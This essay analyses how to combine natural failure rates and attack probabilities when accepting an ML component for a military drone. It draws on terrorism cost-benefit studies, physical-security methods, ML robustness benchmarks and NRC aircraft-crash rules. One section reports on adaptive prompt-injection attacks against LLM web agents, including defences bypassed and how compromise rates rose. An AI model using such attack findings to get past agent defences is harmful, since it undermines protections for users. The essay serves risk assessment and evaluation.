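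An earlier working paper, LaTourrette and Willis (2007), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, gives the calculation in full. The border agency's preferred version of the rule would cost about $360 million a year. For the losses from terrorism, LaTourrette and Willis used an insurance-industry model that covers dozens of types of attack on several thousand targets. It predicted an average of 450 deaths and $1.3 billion in property losses a year. Depending on how they valued deaths and injuries, the total came to between $2.7 billion and $5.2 billion. The rule would break even if it reduced the risk by

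$$R_c = \frac{\text{annual cost of the rule}}{\text{annual loss from terrorism}},$$

which is 13% for the lower loss and 7% for the higher one. When they also halved and doubled the level of risk, and tried a narrower measure of the cost of injuries, the answer ranged from 3.5% to 35%.

The unknown in this calculation is how well the rule works, rather than the attack probability that the drone official lacks. Experts supply attack probabilities to the model twice a year, so the loss estimate already includes them. If the true loss were a tenth of $2.7 billion, the rule would cost more than the damage it prevented, even if it worked perfectly.

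LaTourrette and Willis also describe a version closer to *p\**, which divides the annual cost of the rule by the loss from a single attack to find how many attacks a year the rule would have to prevent to break even. For a nuclear detonation, the model's average loss is $42 billion. Using a somewhat higher cost for the rule, $425 million a year, they found that the rule would break even if it prevented one detonation every 100 years. With the model's highest loss, $625 billion, preventing one every 1,400 years would be enough.

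These numbers refer to detonations prevented. If a rule stopped only one detonation in ten, it would prevent one per century only if terrorists would otherwise detonate a bomb every ten years, which is a much more alarming assumption about them. The drone official could make a similar mistake by confusing attempted attacks with successful ones. The break-even rate is one attempted attack in 75 engagements. If attempts succeed as often as *w* allows, that corresponds to one successful attack in about 250 engagements.

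LaTourrette and Willis recognise that a break-even analysis shows only what a rule needs to achieve, so someone still has to estimate what it will achieve. Greenfield, Willis and LaTourrette later returned to that problem in *Assessing the Benefits of U.S. Customs and Border Protection Regulatory Actions*, a volume of RAND conference proceedings for the Department of Homeland Security. The estimate is easier for the official, because a red team can test a component against patches, while nobody can test a passport rule against a sample of terrorists.

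### Assuming that the attack happens

Engineers who protect nuclear sites often leave out the attack probability altogether. Biringer and Danneels, in *Risk Assessment Methodology for Protecting Our Critical Physical Infrastructures*, give the full equation from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory:

$$R = P_A\,(1-P_E)\,C.$$

This is the earlier product of threat (*P*<sub>A</sub>), vulnerability (1 − *P*<sub>E</sub>) and consequence (*C*), where *P*<sub>E</sub> is the probability that the security system defeats an attack. Biringer and Danneels choose *P*<sub>A</sub> by asking, for example, whether a hostile group exists, has the means to attack, and has targeted the site. The answers lead to a label from "very low" to "high", which they use mainly to rank threats.

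Setting *P*<sub>A</sub> to 1 leaves (1 − *P*<sub>E</sub>)*C*, called conditional risk. It suits the engineering taught in Garcia (2007), *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, a textbook on combining detection, delay and response. An engineer can work out how long a fence delays an intruder without knowing whether an intruder will come. For the drone, if every failure counts as 1, the conditional risk is *w*.

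Durán, Wyss and colleagues explain in *Risk-Informed Management of Enterprise Security* that analysts often ignore the attack probability because attacks on such sites are too rare for a reliable estimate. These doubts go back to Norman Rasmussen, who led the 1975 reactor safety study that established the modern method of calculating nuclear accident risks. When others proposed extending the method to security, he concluded that it could not quantify the risk from malicious acts.

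Another reason to assume an attack comes from *Frequency of attack and the safeguards and security risk evaluation process*, a conference paper on US nuclear facilities that responds to proposals to save money by putting a low attack frequency into the risk equation. Its premise is that attacks are rare because the sites are so well protected. If so, an agency that cuts protection because attacks are rare may make them more likely. The premise is plausible, but attacks could also be rare because few people wanted to attack, and the record alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

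If the official sets *p* to 1, they cannot compare the result with most of the numbers they care about. A conditional risk of 0.30 is 300 times the natural failure rate of 0.001, but whether attack is the larger danger depends on *p*. The official also should not compare 0.30 with a threshold for total risk. With τ = 0.005, the original component would fail this comparison, even though its merged figure is only 0.0013 if *p* is 0.001.

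Conditional risks from different attacks cannot be added together either. The success rates in the earlier set of ten attacks sum to 48%, but that is not the probability of any event, because the adversary picks one attack per engagement. Durán and colleagues point out that combining scenarios requires attack probabilities, and that adversaries who choose between scenarios violate the usual assumption of independence.

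Durán and colleagues also find conditional risk a poor guide to spending. Engineers usually calculate *P*<sub>E</sub> for a design basis threat, a description of the attackers the system must be able to defeat. Suppose that threat is six intruders, and the guards can already defeat ten. Paying for enough guards to defeat fifteen would barely change *P*<sub>E</sub>, even though the site would be much harder to attack. They therefore propose replacing the attack probability with a measure of how difficult the attack is. This measure would help a programme find the easiest attack on the drone, but it would not produce a failure probability to compare with τ.

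Assuming that an attack happens still requires some guesses about the adversary. *Empirical Risk Analysis Methodology for Adversarial Threats against Critical Infrastructure* criticizes the water industry's design basis threats for this reason. It attributes a gap in the physical security of community water systems to models that depend on assumptions about the attacker's aims and abilities. For the drone, somebody still has to decide which attacks belong in the stated attack set.

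### Ranges that are too wide

Wyss (2022), in *Risk Informed Management of Enterprise Security (RIMES)*, describes a dilemma with ranges. If analysts leave out the uncertainty about attacks, decision makers may act on misinformation, but if analysts include all of it, the result is too uncertain to act on. Suppose *p* could be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.1. The merged figure then runs from 0.0010 to 0.031. That range extends both below and above τ = 0.005, so the official can't use it to decide whether to accept.

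However, whether a range is too wide depends on *p\**, which engineers can change. If the security team reduced *w* from 0.30 to 0.04 without affecting *r*, the merged figure would be at most 0.0049 anywhere in that range, and the component would pass without a better estimate of *p*. Wyss's dilemma is serious for a site where a successful attack would be a catastrophe and nobody can make success very unlikely, but less so for a component that can still be improved.

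The length of the forecast matters too. Wyss accepts that intelligence can support a useful attack probability for protecting known targets in the short term, but rejects it as a basis for long-term decisions. An officer who has just seen patches in a captured warehouse may be able to give a narrow range for next week, but the official deciding whether to buy the drone needs a range for its whole service life.

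Setting the ends of the range is a judgement, and the upper end largely determines the worst case. Wyss lists what must happen before an attack: a hostile group must exist, want the outcome, find a weakness, obtain the means, accept the chance of failure, accept the cost, and prefer this target to every other. An analyst who overestimated the probability of each of these seven steps by a factor of two would get a *p* 128 times too high. In practice some of the errors would probably cancel out, but the ends of a range from 0.001 to 0.05 differ by only a factor of 50.

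Training can improve such judgements. Bryant (2025), in *Predicting Cyber Attack Probability using Probabilistic Attack Trees*, prefers to ask experts for an interval that they are 90% sure contains the true value. Untrained experts tend to make these intervals far too narrow. Bryant reports that, after training, about 85% of people give 90% intervals that contain the true value about 90% of the time. He uses expert judgement for the probability that an attack succeeds, which testers can later check, and leaves the probability of an attack to intelligence specialists. These specialists rarely learn the correct answer, so it is harder to know whether training has worked for them.

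Even with a well-calibrated 90% interval, the officer believes there is a 10% chance that *p* lies outside it. If the true value of *p* were 0.2, outside the officer's range, the merged figure would be 0.061, nearly four times the supposed worst case. An officer who knows that the component passes if *p* stays below 0.013 may also be tempted to set the upper limit at 0.012, so they should commit to a range before learning *p\**.

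### When acceptance changes the attack probability

The attack probability *p* can depend on whether the official accepts the drone, because an adversary has no reason to print patches for a drone that nobody has deployed. A low *p* before acceptance is therefore weak evidence of a low *p* afterwards, and the official should compare the break-even value *p\** with the attack probability they expect once the adversary knows that the drone is in service.

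Ranking designs by *p\** can also mislead. The results below are for τ = 0.005 and the adversary from earlier who wants three mistaken strikes per 1,000 engagements. Each design is assumed to fail under attack as often as its *w* allows.

| Improvement | Break-even *p\** | Attack probability the adversary needs | Merged figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.0040 |
| Hardening against attack | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.0040 |
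| Stronger hardening that costs reliability | 0.031 | 0.030 | 0.0049 |

Although the stronger hardening more than doubles *p\**, it raises the total risk almost to the threshold, because the component's natural failures double and the adversary attacks three times as often to get the same number of strikes. Against an adversary who gives up when attacks take too many resources, the same design could be the safest of the three, yet the break-even values would be identical.

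Publishing *p\** also creates a problem if the adversary wants the military to withdraw the drone. From a break-even value of one in 75, they could work out that about 134 attacks in 10,000 engagements would push the merged figure past the military's threshold. An official could keep the value secret, but an adversary who learned the test results and the threshold could calculate it with the same formula.

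## What a worst-case test result can contribute to the sum

The break-even value and all the earlier calculations treat *w* = 0.30 as a sound upper bound on how often attacks succeed. A security team is more likely to have the success rate of the best attack it managed to build, and using that rate in the formula instead can make a component look safer than it is.

### Four numbers for failure under attack

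The formula gives the exact failure probability only if its last term uses the average over the attacks that will really occur:

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{attack}) = \sum_{a} P(a \mid \text{attack})\,P(\text{failure} \mid a).$$

Nobody can measure this average in advance, because it depends on which attacks the adversary chooses. The table compares it with three numbers that a report might contain instead. The values are invented, with *p* = 0.01 and a true natural failure rate of 0.001.

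| Number used for failure under attack | Value | Failures per 10,000 engagements |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the attacks that will really occur | 0.20 | 30 |
| True maximum over the stated attack set | 0.30 | 40 |
| Proved upper bound on that maximum | 0.45 | 55 |
| Best attack the test team found | 0.12 | 22 |

This component's actual failure rate is about 30 in 10,000 engagements. The true maximum overstates that rate because the adversary sometimes uses weaker attacks, and the proved bound overstates it further because proved bounds are usually loose. Using either as *w* makes the merged figure an upper bound, but an official may then reject a good component. With τ = 0.005, the proved bound leads to a rejection even though the component meets the threshold.

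Using the test team's 0.12 leads to the opposite mistake. With τ = 0.0025, the official would accept a component whose real figure is 0.0030. The team's best attack can't be better than the best one in the set, so its success rate is a lower bound on the maximum. The adversary, however, may have a better or worse attack than the team's. If this adversary's attacks worked only 5% of the time, the component would fail about 15 times in 10,000 engagements, which is fewer than a sum using 0.12 would give. Such a sum is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the total. Using 0.12 also makes the break-even value too high. With τ = 0.005, *p\** is one engagement in 30 instead of one in 75.

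Even the lower bound can be too high if a team picks its best attack and reports the success rate from the same trials. Suppose a team builds ten attacks that each succeed 20% of the time and tries each one 20 times. On average, the best result of the ten will be roughly 34%, purely by luck. The team can avoid this bias by measuring the chosen attack again on fresh trials.

A test team's result is still good evidence against a component. If an attack from the stated set succeeds 40% of the time in a large retest, *w* is above 0.35, and the component fails a separate threshold of 0.35 whatever other attacks exist. A result of 0.12 does not show that the component passes, because another attack in the set may succeed more often.

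### How bounds pass through the formula

Suppose the official has upper limits for all three inputs, written $r_U$, $w_U$ and $p_U$. Raising *r* or *w* can never lower the merged figure, because their weights, 1 − *p* and *p*, are never negative. Raising *p* is different. It moves weight from *r* to *w*, so it raises the figure only when *w* is the larger of the two. Hence

$$P(\text{failure}) \le (1-p_U)\,r_U + p_U\,w_U \qquad \text{if } w_U \ge r_U.$$

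The condition applies to the limits, so it can fail when a short test campaign leaves $r_U$ high, even though attacks normally make failure more likely. After 300 clean trials, $r_U$ is 0.01. If a proof shows that *w* is at most 0.005 and the intelligence officer judges that *p* is at most 0.5, the formula gives 0.0075. That is too low if nobody attacks, because the natural failure rate could be as high as 0.01. When the condition fails, the official should use $r_U$ alone.

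Combining the two limits also lowers the confidence level. If the limits on *r* and *w* each come from a procedure that is wrong at most 5% of the time, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 10%, so the merged figure has only 90% confidence. This can matter even for limits that engineers call certified. Zhao mentions randomised smoothing, which averages a model's predictions over many randomly altered copies of an input to certify a distance within which no alteration changes the result. This worst-case guarantee rests on random samples, so it has a confidence level, just as the limit on *r* does.

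The separate term for attacks from outside the stated set can now be added. Let *s* be the share of attacks that come from outside. With their chance of success set to 1, the bound becomes

$$P(\text{failure}) \le (1-p)\,r + p\,[(1-s)\,w + s].$$

If one attack in ten comes from outside the set the team studied, the expression in square brackets is 0.37 instead of 0.30, and at *p* = 0.01 the merged figure rises from 0.0040 to 0.0047. If the security team then hardens the component until *w* is 0.05, the expression falls to 0.145, but more than two-thirds of that comes from attacks the team never studied. If the adversary responds by looking for new attacks and *s* rises to 0.5, the expression is 0.525, so the bound is higher than before the hardening.

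The team can reduce *s* by widening the stated set, for example to include adversaries who have stolen a copy of the model. But *w* then has to cover their attacks too, so it will probably rise. The official still needs a value for *s*, which is at least as hard to estimate as *p*.

### A reliability model without an opponent

Some engineering methods combine a component's resistance to disturbances with data on how people will use it, and their results can look like a single figure for natural failure and attack. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes one such method, which estimates the probability that a classifier gets the next input wrong. The paper's simplest example is a classifier that sorts points in a square into two classes.

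1. They divide the square into cells. The closest two data points with different labels are 0.004013 apart, so they use 250 × 250 cells with sides of 0.004 and assume that all points in a cell have the same correct label.
2. They estimate how often each cell will come up in use by smoothing the distribution of the collected data. This gives a probability $Op_i$ for each cell.
3. They draw random points from each cell, all equally likely, and take the share that the classifier gets wrong as the local failure probability $\lambda_i$. If a cell turns out to contain data with different labels, they cautiously set its failure probability to 1.
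4. They weight each cell by its use and add up the results:

$$\lambda = \sum_i Op_i\,\lambda_i.$$

The weighted result for the square is 0.0049, compared with 0.0030 for a plain average over the cells. The weighted result is higher because errors are concentrated near the boundary between the two classes, where inputs are also most common.

The estimate is well below the 1.8% error rate that Dong and colleagues report for the ordinary test set. This may be partly because they label cells that contain no data by a majority vote of the classifier's own predictions. A cell where the classifier is always wrong therefore counts as one where it is always right. They accept that this would be a problem in any region where the classifier performs very badly.

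Images have too many possible cells to check them all, so Dong and colleagues compress each image into a few numbers, use those to estimate how common it is, and test random alterations around a sample of images. For CIFAR10, the set of small photographs that Schwerdtner and colleagues also used, the estimated failure probability was 32% after ordinary training and 9.7% after adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to fool it. Adversarial training also raised the error rate on unaltered test photographs from 8.5% to 16.3%. On handwritten digits, it cut the estimated failure probability from 0.00047 to 0.00018.

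Dong and colleagues also applied the method to two robots. A simulated underwater vehicle had to recognise six objects, such as pipes and oil barrels, and adversarial training lowered its estimated failure probability. A real ground vehicle had to recognise five traffic signs, and adversarial training reduced a standard measure of its detection quality from 0.99 to 0.80. They took the results as a warning that such training can make a component less reliable. In a further test on a hospital decision tool for cancer patients with COVID-19, the method agreed with a simple estimate from 100,000 random samples. This agreement supports the arithmetic, but random sampling does not account for an attacker either.

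Step 3 rules out an opponent by assuming that every point in a cell is equally likely. If one alteration in a million fools the classifier, the cell gets a failure probability of 0.000001, however easily an adversary could find that alteration. Dong and colleagues do not claim otherwise, and they leave the security part of their safety case undeveloped. Their method can improve an estimate of *r*, but its output cannot replace *w*.

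They also compared three methods on four networks, using a single image for each network. One method estimates how often random alterations within a set limit fool the network, another searches for the smallest alteration that fools it, and the third tries to prove that no alteration within the limit can.

| Network | Limit on alterations | Random alterations that fool it | Smallest fooling alteration found | Proof within the limit |
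|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary training | 0.3 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.32 | None |
| Digits, adversarial training | 0.3 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.79 | None |
| Photographs, ordinary training | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.019 | None |
| Photographs, adversarial training | 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.21 | None |

In the first row, random alterations almost never fool the network, so the average is practically 0. The smallest successful alteration the search found is just outside the limit, so the best attack found within the limit succeeds 0% of the time. But the search can miss smaller alterations, and the attempted proof failed, so the only proved upper bound is 1. In the third row, random alterations succeed 42% of the time, while an adversary who can make the alteration that the search found succeeds every time. These examples show how far apart the figures can be, but four images are too few to tell us much about how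 often proofs fail in general.

### Average and worst case on the same network

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 229 networks for *PRBench* and tested them against both random alterations and deliberate attacks. With ordinary training, one network that classifies CIFAR10 photographs stayed correct under 97.6% of small random alterations to images it had classified correctly, but it got none of the test images right under the strongest attack. Training on random noise raised the random-alteration figure to 99.1% and left accuracy under attack at 0%. Adversarial training raised them to 99.6% and 46.3%. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) also describes near-zero worst-case robustness after training on random alterations.

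An official who looked only at random alterations would see a gap of two percentage points between ordinary and adversarial training. The gap under attack is 46 points. But adversarial training also raised the error rate on unaltered images from 5.2% to 16.2%. If those error rates serve as *r* and the failure rates under attack as *w*, the merged figures are equal when

$$0.052(1-p) + 1.00p = 0.162(1-p) + 0.537p,$$

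which gives *p* ≈ 0.19. The network with ordinary training has the lower merged figure unless the adversary attacks about one image in five. Even that depends on the attacks the researchers happened to use. The 0.537 is the best result they found, so the true maximum could be higher, and adversarial training would then pay off only at a higher *p*.

Such benchmarks also let the attacker design a new alteration for every image, whereas the drone's adversary has to choose a patch to print before knowing exactly what the camera will see. Suppose the adversary has two patches, and each fools the component in a different half of all scenes. Whichever patch they print works 50% of the time, but an attacker who could switch patches after seeing each scene would succeed every time. A benchmark result can therefore be too high for a stated attack set made up of printed patches, and the security team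 needs to specify when the adversary chooses the patch.

### Newer reliability methods still leave out the opponent

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to language models. It estimates the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks without a failure. The method groups tasks into domains and subdomains, weights them by expected use, and starts from a set of prior beliefs instead of a single one, which gives a range of answers. It assumes that tasks are independent draws from the operational profile, which suits a model that starts each task with no memory of the last. The paper leaves malicious actors to security analysis.

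*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. Its overall score therefore depends on the mix of questions, as it did for the classifier of cats and dogs. An opponent who could choose the questions would always send the hardest ones from the second set.

Zhao also distinguishes testing to find faults from testing to estimate how often they will matter in use. He cites a study of nine IBM software products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure, on average, once in 5,000 years. Removing 100 of these would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. A long list of faults may therefore matter very little for natural failures. But an attacker who knows how to trigger a 5,000-year fault can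 do so immediately. A red team is right to look for such faults, but the number it finds is not a failure rate.

Testers can sometimes turn a search for faults into a failure estimate by testing the risky cases more often and then correcting for how rare they are in use. To make the correction, they need to know how often each case occurs in the operational profile. In an attack, the adversary chooses those frequencies, and the tester doesn't know what the adversary will choose.

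"Worst case" can also have a different meaning in this literature. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes how to find the weakest support that any reasonable prior belief would give to a claim about a vehicle's classifier. This guards against an assessor whose prior belief is too optimistic. The classifier's inputs still come from a stable operational profile, so the result is a cautious statement about *r* and cannot be used as *w*.

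### When evaluators adapt their attacks

A test team can bring its best result closer to the true maximum by adapting its attacks to the defence. Recent studies of language models have measured the difference this makes, but they cover software that reads text or operates websites, so their percentages do not transfer to a drone's camera.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports the largest increases. The researchers tested 11 defences on one web agent, a program that uses a language model to operate websites, and 10 on another. Attacks adapted to each defence compromised each agent about 92% of the time on average. With a defence called SnapGuard, attacks diverted the first agent 26.7% of the time before adaptation and 90.0% after. With another, DeAction, the compromise rate rose only from 70.4% to 74.1%. Several defences had already failed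 at least 87% of the time before any adaptation, so the 92% average reflects the weakness of the defences more than the effect of adaptation.

If SnapGuard's two numbers applied to the drone, the merged figure at *p* = 0.01 would rise from 0.0037 to 0.010. An official with τ = 0.005 would accept the component on the first result and reject it on the second, although only the testers' method had changed.

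*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises two earlier studies, in which Nasr and colleagues got past twelve published defences more than 90% of the time and Zhan and colleagues got past eight more than 50% of the time. It attributes both results to attackers who could see the model's internal calculations or learn where its decisions change. The stated attack set for the drone excludes people with a copy of the model, so comparable tests would give an upper limit for that set only if the testers had found the best possible attack, which nobody can be sure of.

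Adapting an attack to a defence does not always help the attacker. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a defence outside the language model cut a standard attack's average success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, while an adapted attack's rate was only 2.6%. The researchers warn that they tried one hand-made attack on one weak model, so the 2.6% may reflect a weak attack. An adversary who had both attacks could still use the standard one, so the lower bound on *w* stays at 4.2%.

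*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) also describes only a modest loss of protection under adapted attacks. The most elaborate attacks succeeded in none of the 30 scenarios evaluated. By the rule of three, zero successes in 30 independent trials supports an upper limit of about 10% on the chance that one such attack succeeds, but it supports no limit for attacks that the evaluators did not try.

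These studies give no standard factor by which an official could scale up a test result. The increase ranged from nothing to more than 60 percentage points, depending on the defence and the attackers' skill. A red team can at least report whether it adapted its attacks, how long it worked, and whether its success rate was still rising when it stopped. A rate that has levelled off is more reassuring than one that is still rising, but it is still a lower bound on the worst-case rate.

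### The same average for very different campaigns

Suppose the official does have a sound *w*, and that the true failure probabilities are 0.001 without an attack and 0.30 with one. The merged figure at *p* = 0.01 is 0.0040, so the official should expect about four failures in 1,000 engagements. That average is correct however the attacks are spread over the campaign, but it doesn't determine what will happen in the campaign.

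The adversary might attack each engagement independently with probability 0.01. Or there might be a 99% chance that the adversary never attacks and a 1% chance that they attack every engagement, perhaps because they either find a working patch or don't. In the second case the average is

$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 300 = 3.99,$$

the same as in the first.

| How attacks arrive over 1,000 engagements | Average failures | Chance of no failures | Chance of a very bad campaign |
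|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, 1% of engagements | 4 | 2% | 0.8% chance of 10 or more |
| 1% chance that every engagement is attacked | 4 | 36% | 1% chance of about 300 |
| The same, but a patch always works or never works | 4 | 37% | 0.3% chance of 1,000 |

If the attacks are independent, the campaign will almost certainly include a few mistaken strikes, and the chance of 20 or more is about one in 100 million. If the attacks come all at once, the campaign is much more likely to have no mistaken strikes, but there is a 1% chance of around 300.

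The last row shows that attacks can be linked in whether they succeed, as well as in whether they happen. Drones in one fleet may all run the same model, so a patch that fools one may fool the rest. If the 0.30 describes uncertainty about whether an untested patch works on that model, then a campaign under attack has a 70% chance of no failures and a 30% chance of failing every time. Buying more drones with the same software would not protect against this. Dividing the fleet between two models might, if no single patch fooled both.

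An official who sees only the average of four cannot tell which precautions are worth taking. Suppose the commander suspends the drone after the tenth mistaken strike. If attacks are independent, this rule hardly ever applies, and the average stays at about four. If the adversary attacks every engagement, the tenth mistaken strike comes after about 33 engagements, so the drone hits ten ambulances instead of 300. The average over all campaigns then falls from four to about 1.1. The rule works only if somebody finds out quickly that the targets were ambulances.

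## How regulators treat accidental and deliberate versions of a hazard

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, treats accidental and deliberate aircraft crashes into reactors separately, although the damage may be identical and a regulator concerned with total risk could add the two probabilities. It compares the probability of a serious accidental crash with a threshold. For deliberate crashes, since 2009 it has required designers of new reactors to assume that an airliner hits the plant and to show that the plant would withstand it. Designers can meet this requirement without estimating how likely a deliberate crash is. In April 2026 the NRC decided that the requirement will expire a year later unless it grants an extension, partly because it judged that a deliberate crash had become less likely.

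### An accident threshold based on crash records

The threshold for accidents comes from *Aircraft Hazards* (2010), a chapter of the NRC staff's plan for reviewing licence applications. An applicant meets the siting rules if the probability of an aircraft accident that exposes the public to more radiation than the guidelines allow is "less than an order of magnitude of 10-7 per year". That is roughly one in ten million, but the wording is loose enough for an applicant to argue that two in ten million should pass. Another passage lets staff accept a plant with an expected rate of about one in a million per year if a rigorous, realistic analysis shows that the probability could be lower. The NRC still cited the 2010 text in April 2026.

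Many sites pass on distance alone. A plant 8 miles from an airport passes the airport test if the airport has fewer than 500 × 8² = 32,000 takeoffs and landings a year. At 12 miles the limit is 1,000 × 12² = 144,000. The plant must also be at least 5 miles from most military training routes and 2 miles from the edge of any airway. If it is closer to an airway, staff can estimate the annual probability of a crash as

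$$\text{crashes per mile flown} \times \text{flights per year} \times \frac{\text{effective area of the plant}}{\text{width of the airway}}.$$

For commercial aircraft, NRC staff have used a rate of 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ crashes per mile. If 30,000 flights a year use an airway ten miles wide, and the plant has an effective area of 0.02 square miles, the probability of a crash at the plant is 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ per year, or about one in 42 million. Staff add this to the probabilities for nearby airports and military airspace. Some crashes would not release much radiation, so the probability of a serious release is lower than the total.

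The calculation resembles the attack part of the merged figure, with the crash in place of the attack. It works because aviation records show how often aircraft crash, and a pilot who has lost control does not aim for the weakest part of a reactor. The NRC can sometimes lower the probability of a crash too, by recommending that military flights be moved if they pose too high a risk. It has found military authorities willing to change their training routes.

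### Assuming that the airliner hits

The NRC took a different approach in its 2009 rule on deliberate crashes. The applicant assumes that a large commercial aircraft hits the new reactor. Using realistic analyses, and relying less on action by the plant's operators, the applicant then has to show that:

- the reactor core stays cooled, or the containment structure around it stays intact; and
- the spent fuel stays cooled, or the pool that holds it stays intact.

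As with conditional risk in physical protection, the applicant does not estimate how often anyone attacks. The large commercial aircraft serves as the stated attack set. But the result is a pass or a fail rather than a probability, and the analysis is realistic rather than worst-case. A reactor that passes might still fail if the aircraft strikes in an unusually damaging way, so a pass does not establish that *w* is zero.

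The NRC originally proposed that designers avoid or reduce the effects of a crash only "to the extent practicable". After public comments, it removed that qualification and required every new design to meet the criteria. Accidental crashes could therefore be so unlikely at a reactor under the airway in the example that its designers need not plan for them, but the reactor would still have to withstand a deliberate crash.

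The NRC had already left aircraft attacks out of the design basis threat that a plant's guards must be able to defeat. It reasoned that private guards cannot reasonably defend a plant against an airliner and that the law does not require reactor owners to defend against enemies of the United States, and neither reason was about probability. Rather than requiring guards to stop such attacks, in February 2002 it ordered the owners of all operating reactors to prepare for large fires and explosions from any cause. A plan for cooling the core after a large fire is useful whether the fire began with an accident or an attack, so the NRC did not have to weigh the two causes against each other.

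The NRC considered those preparations necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, the standard a reactor must meet to get a licence. It described the 2009 rule as an enhancement beyond that standard. That classification made the rule easier to remove later, because the NRC could ask whether an enhancement was worth its cost.

### How the attack probability came back

In April 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC and other agencies to put expiry dates on certain regulations. The NRC included the aircraft rule in its first attempt that December, but withdrew that part in January after receiving what it classed as significant adverse comments (NRC, 2026). According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule*, the aircraft rule attracted more attention than any other regulation the NRC had selected as obsolete.

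The NRC tried again in April with *The Sunset Rule* (2026), which ends the aircraft requirement on 8 April 2027 unless the NRC extends it, by up to five years at a time, after asking the public about its costs and benefits. The NRC argues that the requirement was never needed for adequate protection and that other regulations still cover aircraft accidents and large fires. It adds that airport security and harder access to cockpits have made a deliberate crash "significantly less likely" since 2009. The timing is doubtful for cockpits, since US airlines had to fit reinforced doors by April 2003. The NRC does not estimate the probability of a deliberate crash before or after these changes.

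A new reactor passes or fails the 2009 test regardless of that probability. Whether the test is worth its cost does depend on it, because protection against a crash brings little benefit if nobody attempts one. If protection costs *K*, lowers the probability of a large release after a crash by Δ, and a large release would cost *L*, then it pays for itself when the probability of a deliberate crash over the reactor's life is above

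$$\frac{K}{\Delta \times L}.$$

The table applies this to three designs, using invented numbers and a loss of $100 billion for each.

| Design | Cost of protection | Chance of a large release after a crash, without and with protection | Break-even probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large reactor with strong containment | $10 million | 0.15 and 0.05 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Small reactor without strong containment | $50 million | 0.55 and 0.05 | 1 in 1,000 |
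| Small reactor that seldom releases much | $50 million | 0.15 and 0.05 | 1 in 200 |

Suppose better security lowered the probability of a deliberate crash over a reactor's life from 1 in 300 to 1 in 3,000. For the designs in the top two rows, protection would be worth its cost at the old probability but not at the new one. For the design in the bottom row, it would not be worth its cost at either. A drop in probability therefore reverses the decision only if it crosses the break-even value, and "significantly less likely" is too vague to show whether it does.

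In 2009 the NRC estimated the rule's costs but not its benefits. The main benefit it named was an "improvement in knowledge" of how new reactors would cope with such a crash, and it judged that the qualitative benefits outweighed the costs. It now says that important assumptions in that analysis have changed, including its expectation of few applications for new reactors over the next 20 years. It has since received several. More reactors raise the total cost, but they also raise the number of reactors protected. If the cost and benefit per reactor stay the same, the number of applications doesn't affect whether the rule is worthwhile.

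The NRC's other change is more persuasive. The 2009 analysis assumed large reactors with strong containment, so most of the cost was in carrying out the assessment. Many companies now want to build small or advanced reactors that may not have such containment, and designing them to withstand an airliner would cost much more. But the NRC accepts that these reactors may have less inherent protection against a crash, which makes added protection more valuable. In the table, the small reactor in the middle row costs five times as much to protect as the large one and gains five times as much, so the break-even probability is the same. The NRC argues that the new designs' smaller size and passive safety at least partly offset their lack of containment, as in the bottom row. Whether this is true depends on the design, which the assessment was meant to investigate.

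A cost-benefit test can also allow much more risk from attacks than the NRC allows from accidents. If the probability of a deliberate crash over a 60-year life is just under 1 in 1,000, protecting the small reactor in the middle row costs slightly more than it is worth. Without protection, its annual probability of a large release from such a crash is about 9 in a million, roughly 90 times the level at which designers must plan for accidental crashes. The ratio comes from invented numbers, but a similar gap could arise wherever a regulator uses a fixed threshold for accidents and a cost-benefit test for attacks.

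### What the commenters said

Six submissions on the first attempt, from three private citizens, two state agencies and an academic organisation, led the NRC to reconsider its position on aircraft. Some of these commenters argued that the rule had been meant to raise safety above the legal minimum, so ending it would lower safety. The NRC answered that adequate protection would remain. That may show that it can legally end the rule, but it does not answer the objection, since a plant can become less safe and still meet the minimum. The NRC accepts that designers of some reactors will no longer have to consider deliberate crashes.

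Commenters also objected that the regulation on fires and explosions covers what operators do after an event, while the aircraft rule covers how engineers design the plant. The NRC replied that the regulation does cover fires caused by aircraft, but agreed that the two have "slightly different objectives". The difference seems more than slight, because an owner can rewrite an emergency procedure at any time but can't easily thicken the walls of a finished reactor. In 2009 the NRC encouraged designers to deal with large fires early, because adding protection after the design stage costs more.

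Another objection concerned Part 53, a new set of licensing rules that the NRC had cited to support its decision before finishing them. The NRC answered that Part 53 illustrates how its thinking has changed, and that the final version leaves out the aircraft requirement. But the NRC left it out for the same reasons it gives for ending the 2009 rule, so the omission adds no evidence.

The NRC conceded that owners of some existing plants could change features that protect against aircraft, subject to its normal safety evaluation of changes. It also agreed that it needs a proper cost-benefit analysis before it removes the rule, and promised to publish one for comment. But it set an expiry date first, so the rule would now lapse if the evidence is inconclusive. Supporters, who had to show in 2009 that the rule was worth adopting, now have to persuade the NRC to extend it.

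### Changes since April 2026

According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Moves to Again Sunset Aircraft Impact Assessment Rule* (2026), a law firm's summary, the requirement will stay in force until at least 8 April 2027, and the NRC will decide whether to extend or remove it after another round of comments.

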